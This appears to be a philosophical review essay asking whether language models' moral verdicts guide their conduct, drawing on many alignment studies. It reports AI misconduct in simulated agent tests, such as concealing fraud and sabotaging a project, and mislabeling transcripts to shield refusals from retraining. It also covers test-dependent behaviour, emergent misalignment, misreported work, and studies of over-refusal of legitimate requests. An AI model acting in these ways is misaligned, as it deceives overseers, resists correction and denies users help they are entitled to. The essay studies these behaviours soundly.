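Economists distinguish between people's stated preferences and their revealed preferences, which are inferred from their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applied this distinction to language models by comparing the principles they gave in answer to general questions with their decisions in detailed scenarios. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared six models' stated values with the actions they chose in light of those values, and found substantial gaps that varied by value, culture and topic.

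Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the choices in *Alignment Revisited* were still hypothetical. In one condition, researchers asked a model whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save five. In another, they told the model it controlled a trolley heading for five people and asked whether it would switch tracks. No model would plausibly infer that it was really at the switch. A mismatch between the two answers is a conflict between two verdicts, like the one Nunes and co-authors found between questionnaires. It is a reason to doubt that the abstract answer expresses a plan, but it doesn't show a model acting against its verdict.

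The size of the gap also depends on which answers researchers allow. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by choosing between pairs. They inferred a second ranking for each model from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas, and scored how well the two rankings matched, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 no relation. When models had to pick a side every time, Llama 3.1 405B scored about 0.2. When the researchers let it answer "depends" or "equal" in the abstract comparisons, and excluded those answers, it scored about 0.7. When they allowed such answers in the dilemmas too, many models' scores fell to around zero or below, because few definite choices remained.

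Part of the reported gap between what models say and what they do comes from forcing them to rank values when they have no ranking. A model without a ranking could still have plans. Most people couldn't say whether truthfulness outranks privacy in general, but they still decide what to tell a nosy neighbor. The plan reading has a more serious problem if a model also answers "depends" when it has all the details of a particular dilemma, because a planning state should settle what to do at least some of the time.

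Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of values in its system prompt before giving it the dilemmas. This often made the model's choices match the ranking less closely, and consistently did so for Claude models. If the ranking had summarized a plan, we wouldn't expect a reminder of the ranking to have this effect.

Models don't reliably act on their stated values even when they reason about them first. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) used 4,941 scenarios in which models stated values, reasoned about them and wrote dialogue. The dialogue often departed from the stated values. Correcting the finished dialogue improved the match more reliably than correcting the reasoning, which suggests that the reasoning had limited control over the dialogue. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that some of 13 models used sophisticated moral principles to justify choices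 typical of much less mature moral thinking. It proposes that these models are moral ventriloquists, which have learned how mature moral reasoning sounds.

### Choices that the model has to carry out

Wang and colleagues made 20 models perform the tasks they chose. Models chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The researchers' estimates imply that a model choosing between two otherwise similar questions would pick the one with the unwelcome answer only about 14% of the time. All 20 models tended to avoid requests for ethical judgments.

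These are real choices, but they don't conflict with any verdict the researchers collected. A woman can dislike telling her friends hard truths but still think she should, and do it when a friend asks. To turn the design into a moral test, researchers could first ask a model whether it would be wrong to avoid a hard question in order to spare itself an awkward answer, and then give it the choice.

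Two other studies suggest that models can give consistent answers without behaving accordingly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven models to compare outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. Their answers were so consistent that a single ranking for each model and topic predicted 94.4% of held-out comparisons. As the title indicates, these preferences still did not work as incentives. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to predict their choices in the final round of several games, when a player has no later moves to consider. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would get for itself. Results for the partner's payoff and the environment varied by game and model. A verdict may therefore guide a model's behavior on some topics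 but not others.

### Predicting one's own conduct

A user deciding whether to give a model access to her email might ask it what it would do. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether such answers are informative. They measured how often 12 models misbehaved, or succeeded, under the different conditions of nine evaluations, and asked the models to predict these rates. One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back, separately for each academic subject. The correlations between predicted and measured rates show how well the models identified the conditions in which the rate was higher, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none.

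| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, given its own record in other conditions | +0.19 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The model, given the same questions but asked about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the same questions | +0.35 |

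The models could predict to some extent how AI assistants behave, but almost nothing about how they themselves differed from other assistants. Larger models were not significantly better. Models gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. When Blandfort and Pawar gave only a description of the situation, models predicted rates of harmful behavior 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

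"I wouldn't do that" therefore looks like a report about AI assistants rather than human attitudes. But someone can have a real plan and still forecast badly. A man who sincerely plans to stay sober at a wedding may expect to drink, or may say he will stay sober and be wrong. If a model's "I would never give in" expresses a resolution, the model will give the same answer for every subject. Blandfort and Pawar's method scores a constant answer as zero, so the low correlation would not be evidence against the resolution. Stronger evidence against it is that models that almost ruled out giving in did give in.

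Earlier studies had more encouraging results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Binder and co-authors, who fine-tuned models to predict their own behavior in hypothetical cases. These models did better than other models fine-tuned to predict the same behavior. Critics replied that models are generally good at predicting similar models, and that a model is most similar to itself. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on a record of its own behavior also changes that behavior, so the model partly describes how it behaved before the training.

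A task in *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) is closer to moral deliberation. A model gives the probability that it would take each of two actions in an ethical dilemma. Separately, it predicts what it would conclude if it reasoned through the dilemma step by step. A planner who trusts her own reflection should give similar answers to both questions, because expecting reflection to change her mind is already a reason to reconsider.

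### Doing what one has called wrong

In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reported tests of 16 models acting as email agents for fictional companies. The researchers gave the models a goal that conflicted with the company's direction, threatened to replace them, or did both, and wrote the scenarios so that honest responses seemed bound to fail. Models from every developer committed serious misconduct in at least some cases. Sometimes a model wrote in its reasoning that an option was unethical and then chose it.

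The model had noted the ethical problem in those runs, so ignorance can't explain what it did. It may have used "unethical" in Hare's inverted-commas sense, to mention an objection that other people would raise. Or it may have given the moral objection some weight but decided that its goal mattered more. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, wrote that national security justified a breach of confidentiality. Gibbard's account of moral wrongness allows for such decisions.

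Misconduct almost disappeared when the models faced neither a threat nor a conflict. They then had little reason to misbehave, so this result doesn't show that their moral verdicts were restraining them.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports substantial progress on the original tests but describes new failures. In one simulation, a founder who is closing his startup asks an agent for help with paperwork that would hide a payment to himself. GPT-5.5 altered company records in a way that could conceal evidence in 13 of 20 runs, DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produce failures, so these figures aren't a fair ranking of the models.

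GPT-5.5's behavior varied a lot between runs. In the main example, it helped the founder and never said that it was helping to hide fraud. In another run, it pointed out that the notice to investors would be misleading and refused to send it. In a third, it first helped, then went against the founder's wishes and warned the investors. The model may not have reached a verdict in the main example, which is different from acting against one, because a plan can't guide conduct in a situation that the model doesn't recognize.

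The same researchers also found a case where models acted on a moral verdict when they weren't supposed to. They gave Claude models transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked them to label whether it had followed the instruction. The correct answer was always "no". When the researchers said that developers would use transcripts labeled "no" to train such refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When they said that developers would instead use transcripts labeled "yes" for this, it gave the wrong label 3.3% of the time.

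This is some of the best evidence for the plan reading. The wrong labels weren't refusals, so a trained habit of refusing can't explain them. They depended on what effect the label would have, and in their written reasoning the models often approved of the refusal they were protecting. The approval and the protection seem to have had a common source here. Models from other developers gave far fewer wrong labels, but the transcripts involved issues on which Claude models tend to have strong views. The wrong labels also count against reading Claude's professed commitment to honesty as a plan that settles such cases, since Opus 4.8 could have declined to give a label.

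### Refusing to help people evade bad rules

A model may also refuse to do things that its own verdicts would allow. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 complied with 24% of requests that would break a moral rule, while Grok 4.2 carried out requests that other models refused. Claude's low rate of compliance could come from moral principles or from general caution.

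*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested this kind of caution with 1,290 invented requests for help evading a rule. In most of them there was a good reason to break the rule, because it was unjust or absurd, came from an authority with no right to impose it, or deserved an exception. One example is a housing policy that discriminates by family status. The rest were controls, with fair rules that deserved compliance.

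Across 18 model versions from seven families, the models failed to help with 75.4% of the requests to evade bad rules, counting replies that offered sympathy or other suggestions but not the help the user wanted. They helped with the other 24.6%, compared with 4.2% of the controls, so they did distinguish between the two to some extent. Danger doesn't explain most of the refusals, since the models still refused 59.6% of the time when helping required no dangerous knowledge.

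Pattison and colleagues measured whether responses discussed reasons why a rule might not deserve compliance. Responses did so in 57.5% of the cases with bad rules and 4.5% of the controls. A response counted even if it disagreed that those reasons undermined the rule, so the data don't show whether the models judged the rules illegitimate. They therefore don't establish the paper's claim that models often recognize that a rule is questionable and refuse anyway. Human reviewers also found that the model used to classify the responses too readily classified them as discussing the issue.

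To find a mismatch, researchers would have to ask each model, in a separate conversation, whether the rule deserves to be obeyed and whether an assistant may help someone evade it. The second question is necessary because a tenants' adviser may think a rule is unjust and still decline to help a family break it, for fear that the family will lose their home.

Lazar thinks that training models to obey their own rules has the unfortunate side effect of making them obsessed with getting users to obey theirs. If so, the refusals may have little to do with the models' verdicts, and a model that refuses would resemble a person in the grip of a norm she doesn't accept. Lazar also recalls that when he was looking for people who had asked online how to get around unjust rules, OpenAI's Codex refused to help, whereas Claude explained its reluctance and relented when he addressed its concerns. This is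 only an anecdote, but a refusal that can be changed by a good answer is more like a plan than one that can't.

### An invented example

Suppose researchers ask two models whether each of the same 100 acts is wrong and then, in separate sessions, give each model the chance to perform every act as an agent. In this made-up example, each model calls 80 of the acts wrong and 20 permissible.

| | Performs, of the 80 acts it calls wrong | Performs, of the 20 acts it calls permissible |
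|---|---|---|
| First model | 8 (10%) | 14 (70%) |
| Second model | 32 (40%) | 8 (40%) |

The first model's conduct fits the plan reading. It lapses when it performs 8 acts it calls wrong, but not when it leaves 6 permissible acts undone, because nobody has to do everything that is permissible. The second model is just as likely to perform an act whether it calls it wrong or permissible. Unless it failed to recognize the acts in its work, its verdicts don't seem to guide its conduct. They could be reports of attitudes or detached verdicts, and an externalist such as Brink could still call them moral judgments.

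The first model's numbers have other possible explanations. Its developer may have trained the verdicts and the refusals separately, so they match without a common source. Or the model may act on its estimate of what most people think, which will often agree with its own verdict.

Cases where a model's verdict differs from its estimate of majority opinion can test the second explanation. Suppose the first model's verdict and estimate differ in 30 of the 100 cases, and its conduct follows the verdict in 24 of these and the estimate in 6. If its conduct were equally likely to follow either, it would follow the verdict in 24 or more of the 30 cases only about once in 1,400 tries. So the model isn't simply doing what it thinks most people would approve of.

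But a model that avoided anything controversial could also appear to act on its own verdicts. Suppose the model is stricter than the majority in 24 of the split cases and more lenient in the other 6. If it refused to perform any of the 30 acts, it would follow its own verdict 24 times and the majority 6 times, which is the result we have. The other numbers allow this too, because the 6 permissible acts that the first model didn't perform could be the 6 on which it is more lenient.

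Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing 15 split cases of each kind. A model that refused everything would match its own verdict in only 15 of the 30 cases. To reach 24, a model would have to perform at least 9 of the acts that it judges permissible but predicts most people would condemn.

Even this wouldn't rule out separately trained refusals, since a developer can be stricter than the majority about some acts and more lenient about others. Testing acts that the developer is unlikely to have covered in training, such as telling a colleague about her own surprise party, would help. If the gap between 10% and 70% persisted for those acts, separate training would be a less plausible explanation.

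### How much weakness of will a plan can bear

People often do what they think they shouldn't, which philosophers call weakness of will. They can still have plans, so the first model's 8 lapses don't show that it has no plans.

A model's lapse rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often it would perform the same acts if it didn't consider them wrong. Suppose a woman used to read her ex-husband's posts nine evenings out of ten, and after resolving to stop, she reads them four evenings out of ten. She lapses 40% of the time, but her plan is clearly having an effect. The second model also performs 40% of the acts it calls wrong, but it would apparently perform 40% of them even if it thought they were fine. How often a model performs acts it calls permissible is a rough guide to how often it would perform the others if it didn't consider them wrong, though the two groups of acts may differ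 in other ways, such as how useful they are for the task.

Hare's theory leaves the least room for lapses, and Brink's externalism sets no limit on them. Gibbard's theory is in between, since it allows a planning state to survive many lapses but not the complete absence of influence that the second model shows.

The pattern of lapses is informative too. The woman is more likely to give in when she is lonely, and she may block her ex-husband's page to make giving in harder. If a model's lapses occur mostly when it is about to fail at its task, and it tries to correct them afterwards, they resemble hers. If it performs about one wrong act in ten regardless of the circumstances, the lapses may come from the random way the software picks its words.

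A weak-willed person acts against her judgment about what to do, all things considered. Some apparent lapses by models don't fit that description. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote that national security justified the breach, its conduct followed its stated conclusion. Researchers looking for weakness of will should ask a model, shortly before it acts, whether it should take the action given everything at stake. A model that answers no and then acts anyway is a better candidate for weakness of will than DeepSeek-R1 was in that case.

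### Whether a model that suspects a test shows its plans

A model might behave well only because it suspects a test, like an employee who follows the rules only when his manager is in the room. Such a model would have a plan, but not the one it professes. In one of the 2025 scenarios, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. Across 500 runs, it said it was in a test 64.8% of the time and that the situation was real 21.4% of the time. It engaged in the misconduct in 6.5% of the runs it called tests and 55.1% of those it called real.

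If the model behaved better because it thought researchers were watching, its plan depended on being watched. Whether the act is wrong doesn't depend on that, so a verdict of "wrong" wouldn't have expressed this plan. But the researchers didn't control whether the model concluded that the scenario was real. The model may have begun continuing the scenario as a thriller, in which the danger is real and the hero takes drastic action. Then "this is real" and the misconduct would both be part of the story, and neither would explain the other. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behavior.

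A model could also misbehave because it suspects a test, since nobody gets hurt in a fiction. In 11 of 20 runs of another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with a research project it had objected to. In 12 runs, it mentioned that the situation might be a test. It interfered in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much with so few runs.

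A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their methods can't detect this, so some of the most advanced models may have behaved well because they recognized the evaluations.

According to plan expressivism, a model that suspects it is being tested could still reveal its plans. A verdict on a hypothetical case can express a plan for that case. So can a choice in a simulation that the model takes to be hypothetical, as long as the model chooses what it would really do. But the researchers would then be comparing two verdicts, rather than a verdict with conduct.

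Researchers can reduce this problem by using acts that are real even in a test. When a model in Wang and colleagues' experiment chose the longer list of words to alphabetize, it had to alphabetize it, whether or not it suspected a test. Similarly, a model that knowingly gives a researcher a false answer about its own work has lied to her, even if everything else in the scenario is invented.

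## Experiments that change a model's training or its internal states

Researchers can retrain a model, or alter its internal activity while it runs, to change either its verdicts or its conduct, and then check whether the other changes too. If a single planning state produces both, changing one should usually change the other.

### Training a model to behave badly

In 2025, Jan Betley and co-authors fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models began to give harmful answers on topics unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds the condition that the behavior must really have changed. A model damaged by fine-tuning might give dangerous medical advice only because it has lost some of its medical knowledge.

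In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether models' professed values change along with their behavior. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, then on the same questions with correct answers. At each stage they measured how harmful the models' answers to provocative prompts were, which options the models said they preferred in hypothetical situations, and how the models rated themselves. The table gives averages over the three sizes, on a scale from 0 to 1.

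| Measure | Original models | After wrong answers | After correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers | Near 0 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Preference for harmful options | Near 0 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Self-rating as harmful | Near 0 | 0.62 | 0.14 |

Fine-tuning on the wrong answers raised all three scores, although the answers were about trivia and didn't mention harm or the models themselves. We would expect this if fine-tuning had changed one state that affects all three. The models' answers to a questionnaire about moral values also shifted and then shifted back. Fine-tuning on insecure code instead of trivia had weaker effects and gave inconsistent questionnaire results.

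But the correct answers restored the models' professed values much more than their behavior. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, since Vaugrante and colleagues counted only the most harmful of ten answers to each prompt. The largest model recovered fairly well, with its harmfulness falling from 0.80 to 0.18. The two smaller ones again professed good intentions but still gave many harmful answers. If a person did that, we would suspect she had only learned what to say.

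A model's description of itself can differ even more from its behavior. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad material, then asked each model whether it was more like a well-behaved AI system or a misaligned one. The models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous sports advice chose the misaligned system at least 96% of the time. The models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the well-behaved one. Yet when these three models answered each question ten times, they gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively. The insecure-code model recognized its own harmless answers 97% of the time when shown them next to an alternative, but recognized its harmful ones only 14%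 of the time.

The models that identified as misaligned fit the idea that a single character produces both a model's words and its conduct. Weckauff and colleagues point out that such a model can describe itself correctly without introspection, because a malicious character would say that it was malicious. The other three resemble hypocrites, or perhaps liars, since a character that slips security holes into a customer's code would be unlikely to admit it. In a preliminary analysis of the models' internal activity, the researchers found that harmful behavior and self-assessment corresponded to nearly perpendicular directions in every model. This suggests that behavior and self-assessment can vary independently, even in the models where they matched.

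Researchers have also changed what a model says about itself to see whether its behavior changes. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned the original GPT-4.1 on self-descriptions collected from a misaligned version of it. The original became misaligned too, mostly in what it did as an agent and much less in what it said. This suggests that self-descriptions affect behavior, but their content may not be what mattered, because a model can pick up another model's traits from its outputs even when those outputs are unrelated to the traits.

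Better early training doesn't seem to protect a model from later misalignment. The four models in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) were trained on different selections of text about AI, and some misbehaved much less than others at first, but narrow fine-tuning misaligned all of them. Later training on harmless material can also hide the misalignment. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes models that passed general tests after such training but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original bad material. A researcher who asked one of these models about its values in an ordinary conversation could easily miss the misalignment.

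### Training a model on written principles

Developers can't write principles for every situation, so it matters whether training on principles changes a model's conduct in cases the training left out. In 2023, Sandipan Kundu and co-authors compared models trained on detailed lists of principles with models trained only to do, roughly, what is good for humanity. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a model with only the general principle behaved quite well and detected harmfulness better than a model trained on human ratings. Specific principles gave the developers more control over particular behaviors. The model with the general principle had to work out what "good for humanity" required, as a planner fills in a partial plan, but it did so from its training data, so its plan could have been close to a conformist's.

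*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) tested this more directly with a charter of seven clauses. The researchers trained models on documents about the whole charter, then fine-tuned them on examples that involved only five of its clauses. These models followed the other two clauses more often than models that had not been trained on the documents, but not reliably. The rate rose from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-air and from 26% to 37% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The documents made no difference for the five clauses in the examples, because the examples alone were enough to teach them. So training on documents about a rule can change a model's behavior even without examples of following that rule, though training on examples works much better.

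Some researchers think that learning the reasons behind rules helps a model apply them to new cases. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) concludes, like several earlier studies, that explanations of values generalize better than rules or demonstrations. One interpretation is that a model learns what sort of character the Assistant is from "I am risk-averse", whereas it learns only about a particular situation from a rule for that situation. If so, training on explanations is the more promising way to produce a plan that covers new cases.

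Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found no such advantage. They wrote three constitutions for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, each with the same five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favor America, and prefer six listed cheeses to six others. The first constitution gave no reasons for the rules, the second described them as binding because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other four rules from American interests.

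The trained models almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies. When the researchers asked why, the model with assigned rules cited its constitution, and the model with the American rationale talked about American interests. But in a test of misconduct by agents, none of the trained models did better than the original gpt-oss-20b, and two did somewhat worse. On a test of factual honesty, they lied about as often as the original did.

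The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rules. In one experiment, they rewarded harmful answers to requests reworded in a particular style. After 60 training steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, up from 8%. The models trained on constitutions had reached 60% by then, and after 120 steps their rate nearly matched the original model's. A model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm resisted about as well, so the delay didn't come from that rule. Reminding the models of their constitution didn't restore their refusals, and it made little difference which reasons for the rules they had learned.

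These results don't show that the models had no plan at the start, because enough pressure can destroy a real plan. The reasoning they wrote before their harmful answers is more informative. In 92% of these cases, the models with constitutions produced an argument that their rules didn't cover the request, compared with only 34% for the original model. People often make excuses of this kind when they break a rule they accept, but they have no reason to if they never accepted it. However, Khursheed and colleagues had earlier trained the models to consider the constitution as they reasoned, and this habit may have persisted after the rules had stopped guiding what the models did.

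Developers can also train a model directly for agreement between its stated principles and its behavior. In *Self-CTRL* (2026), researchers asked a model to state the principles behind its responses and rewarded it when the two matched. They trained the statements to fit the behavior, the behavior to fit the statements, or both. Agreement improved in all three versions, including for principles left out of training.

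The same score can mean different things in these versions. If the model's statements changed to match its behavior, it has become better at reporting its own habits, like a smoker who admits that he smokes. If its behavior changed to match its statements instead, it is more like someone who carries out a plan. The finished models might look alike, so we need to know what the researchers changed in order to tell which happened.

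Researchers have also found that a model may act to protect its existing values from retraining. This is relevant to whether its moral verdicts express plans, because someone with a plan has a reason to stay disposed to carry it out that someone who only reports other people's attitudes lacks.

### Dispositions that nobody described to the model

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Betley and co-authors in which a model learned to take risks from examples that never mentioned risk-taking as a trait. Asked how it tends to choose between lotteries, the model called itself risk-seeking. Dillon Plunkett and co-authors fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using randomly generated weights for the features of each option. A model might learn, for example, to give an apartment's size three times the weight of its price, without ever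 being told the ratio. The models could later report the weights fairly accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training made the reports more accurate.

No text contains those random weights, so the models can't have been repeating what people say about AI assistants. This seems to conflict with Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models know almost nothing about how they differ from other assistants. The results may differ because Betley's and Plunkett's models had just learned one strong disposition, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked about variations in behavior that nobody had deliberately trained. Training also doesn't always enable a model to describe the disposition it learned, since the insecure-code model called itself well-behaved.

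Planners have to notice their lapses to correct them. This would be difficult for a model that could never describe its own dispositions, though an accurate self-description is not by itself a moral judgment.

### Reading and changing activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a feature in them. Researchers might record a model's activations on 500 descriptions of wrong acts and 500 descriptions of permissible ones, and train the probe to tell the two apart. If the probe also works on new descriptions, the activations contain information about which acts are wrong, but the model may not use that information.

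Steering tests whether information in a model's activations affects its verdicts, by adding a direction to those activations while the model runs. Suppose a model has just two activations, which average (3, 1) for descriptions of wrong acts and (1, 1) for permissible ones. The difference, (2, 0), is a direction that may represent wrongness. If the activations are (1, 2) when the model reads about someone borrowing an umbrella, adding the direction once gives (3, 2) and adding it twice gives (5, 2). Researchers then check whether the model condemns the borrower, and whether adding more of the direction strengthens the condemnation.

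*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* applied this method to 14 models and five moral foundations, such as care and loyalty. The researchers computed a direction for each foundation from about 200 short scenarios. Adding a direction moved a model's answers to a moral questionnaire roughly in proportion to the amount added, in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. Adding the directions also shifted answers about political ideology as research on people would predict. All five foundations were already present in models that had only been pre-trained. Fine-tuning strengthened some directions and weakened others, in ways that varied between model families.

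This shows that the models' moral answers don't depend only on surface features of the wording. But a reporter needs a representation of wrongness just as much as a planner does. If somebody strengthened whatever represents "forbidden by the tribe" in the anthropologist's brain, she would start whispering warnings about harmless names, yet at home she would go on saying whatever names she liked. A questionnaire would detect the change in what she says but not that her conduct stayed the same. *Tracing Moral Foundations* measured answers to questionnaires, so its results can't show whether the models are planners or reporters.

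Steering may also only change how the model interprets the question. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) found separate directions for rule-based and consequence-based moral reasoning. Adding them shifted a model's answers about as much as rewriting the question in terms of rules instead of consequences. A speaker giving detached verdicts would also answer differently if the question invited a different point of view, so this result fits the detached reading at least as well as the plan reading.

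### Whether the machinery is specifically moral

A direction or component that changes moral answers might respond to moral content, to evaluation in general, or just to the word "morally". To separate these possibilities, Liga, Yu and Magnini wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in a few words (*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, 2026). One pair contrasts comforting a crying child with mocking the child. Other pairs differ in prudence, etiquette, beauty or the quality of evidence. Five people who didn't know the study's purpose checked which standard each pair involved.

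In each of 14 models, the researchers had located ten attention heads (components that carry information from earlier words to later ones) that helped produce moral answers. When the prompt contained the word "morally", these heads' share of the effect was as large for answers about the other standards as for moral answers. Without the word, their share was slightly larger for the other standards. On 400 moral scenarios from another source, switching off these heads removed 37% to 39% of the difference between the models' ratings of acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads.

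Gibbard would expect some of this, because he explains "ought" in terms of planning, both for moral questions and for practical ones such as whether to wear a warm enough coat. The models did represent the difference between standards, and removing that information from eight models slightly weakened moral verdicts in seven. But the ten heads mattered nearly as much for phrases in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody has done anything. That person has nothing to decide, so the heads seem to serve evaluation in general, which a model that reports human attitudes would also need.

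Liga and colleagues tested internal features that had seemed to pick out moral prompts and found that most responded mainly to the word "morally" or "ethically" at the end of the prompt. Researchers in other studies who steer such features might think they are changing a moral stance when they are only strengthening the effect of a word.

### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for two directions in the internal states of three small chat models. One distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, and the other distinguished requests the model refused from those it accepted. If refusing a request were just judging it harmful, the two directions should be the same.

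Researchers found that language models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. They gave models harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights", and asked whether each request could cause harm. When the researchers added the harmfulness direction to the models' internal states, the models tended to say that it could. When they added the refusal direction instead, the models tended to say "no", which was the correct answer but is also how a refusal begins. Without the question about harm, adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests. When the researchers fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests, the models' internal representation of harmfulness hardly changed.

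So changing the judgment changed the conduct, but the reverse was mostly not true. This looks a lot like Brink's account of moral motivation, in which a belief and a separate desire together produce an action. A model that has learned to comply but still represents the request as harmful resembles Victor, who knows that reading his flatmate's letters is wrong but doesn't care.

A plan expressivist can reply that harmfulness is different from wrongness. Whether a request could hurt somebody is a factual question that both the planner and the amoralist can answer. Adding the harmfulness direction may therefore have given the models a false belief that a request could hurt somebody, and their plan not to hurt people then led them to refuse. On this interpretation, the plan would connect the two directions that Zhao and colleagues found, and nobody has yet isolated it.

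### Character traits and emotions

A direction can also correspond to a character trait. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, researchers extracted such "persona vectors" and found that how far fine-tuning moved a model along a vector was strongly correlated with how strongly the model then showed the trait. For example, fine-tuning on math problems with invalid solutions made models more inclined to be evil. The researchers could also use the vectors to flag suspicious data before training on it. A model's tendency to describe a disposition it was trained to have may have an equally simple basis. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a single steering vector could reproduce this tendency, though the vector for one kind of disposition didn't work for others.

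If the same vector makes a model act maliciously and call itself malicious, its words and conduct have some common source. But a trait is much less specific than a plan. A cruel person and a kind person might both plan never to read other people's letters, and we couldn't tell from a vector for kindness whether a model had that plan.

Emotions matter more for Gibbard's account of moral wrongness, which involves guilt and resentment. Wes Gurnee and co-authors (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mention a finding by Sofroniew and co-authors that the same internal directions encode an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a character in a story or the Assistant. So if a direction for guilt became active after a model lied, we couldn't conclude that the Assistant was in anything like a state of guilt. The model might be representing that a person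 in its position would feel guilty, or that the user does. A sentimentalist who defines an emotion by its effects would want to know whether this activity caused the model to admit the lie.

### Changing what a model would say if asked

Gurnee and co-authors developed a way to identify words a model is ready to produce, even if it doesn't produce them. For each word, they find the direction in the model's internal states that on average makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. In one example, a user writes that all his pain is gone after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol. Partway through his sentence, the directions for "unsafe" and "dangerous" were already active in the fine-tuned model, but not in the same model before fine-tuning.

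The researchers predicted that if a model's silent reasoning relies on such directions, training what it would say in a situation should change what it does there. They took 10,000 unfinished tasks and interrupted each with a question, such as what the most honest action would be. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reflections based on principles from Anthropic's constitution, then fine-tuned it to produce those reflections without seeing the principles. They never trained it directly on honest behavior, and they never asked it to reflect in the later tests.

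In one test, the model had to summarize its progress as an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had planted one instead. On a scale from 0 (openly admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real), average dishonesty fell from 0.25 in the original model to 0.07 in the modified one. When the researchers removed 176 word directions related to ethics and reflection from the modified model, its dishonesty rose to 0.22. Removing the same directions from the original model had no effect.

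In another test, the model was instructed to deceive users, for instance by exaggerating a client's legal risks to earn higher fees. The training reduced its deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing ethics-related directions raised it to 0.23. This result is harder to interpret because the removal also made the original model more deceptive.

This is probably the best experimental evidence for the plan reading. When the researchers changed what the model would say about honesty, its conduct changed too, although they hadn't trained its conduct. In the first test, one set of internal directions accounted for nearly all of the change. Learning only to report Anthropic's principles would not explain why the model confessed to planting a bug. But many of the reflections included decisions about what to do in the task at hand, so the training may have taught the model to make decisions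 as well as to voice principles. It would help to train another copy on reflections about what most people would think of the same acts. If that copy became equally honest, training on any talk about ethics might produce the improvement, and the case for a plan would be weaker.

The same researchers also compared a model's own preferences with its knowledge of other people's. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between goals such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap. They then wrote the opening of its answer so that it began by choosing the option it had rejected. The direction for the word "BUT" became strongly active. This didn't happen in the model before fine-tuning, or when the forced answer got a third person's preference wrong, such as by having a campaigner for cheaper living choose to raise food prices.

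Fine-tuning had therefore given the model some internal sign of its own preferences that was absent from its knowledge of other people's. But the sign had little effect on what the model wrote. When the forced answer was the option it had originally rejected, it went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases, compared with only 3% when the forced answer was a factual error or a mistake about someone else's preference. We would expect a person with a firm plan to object if someone misstated her preference. Sonnet 4.5 usually didn't object, although it did correct mistakes about other people.

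### The experiment that would separate the readings

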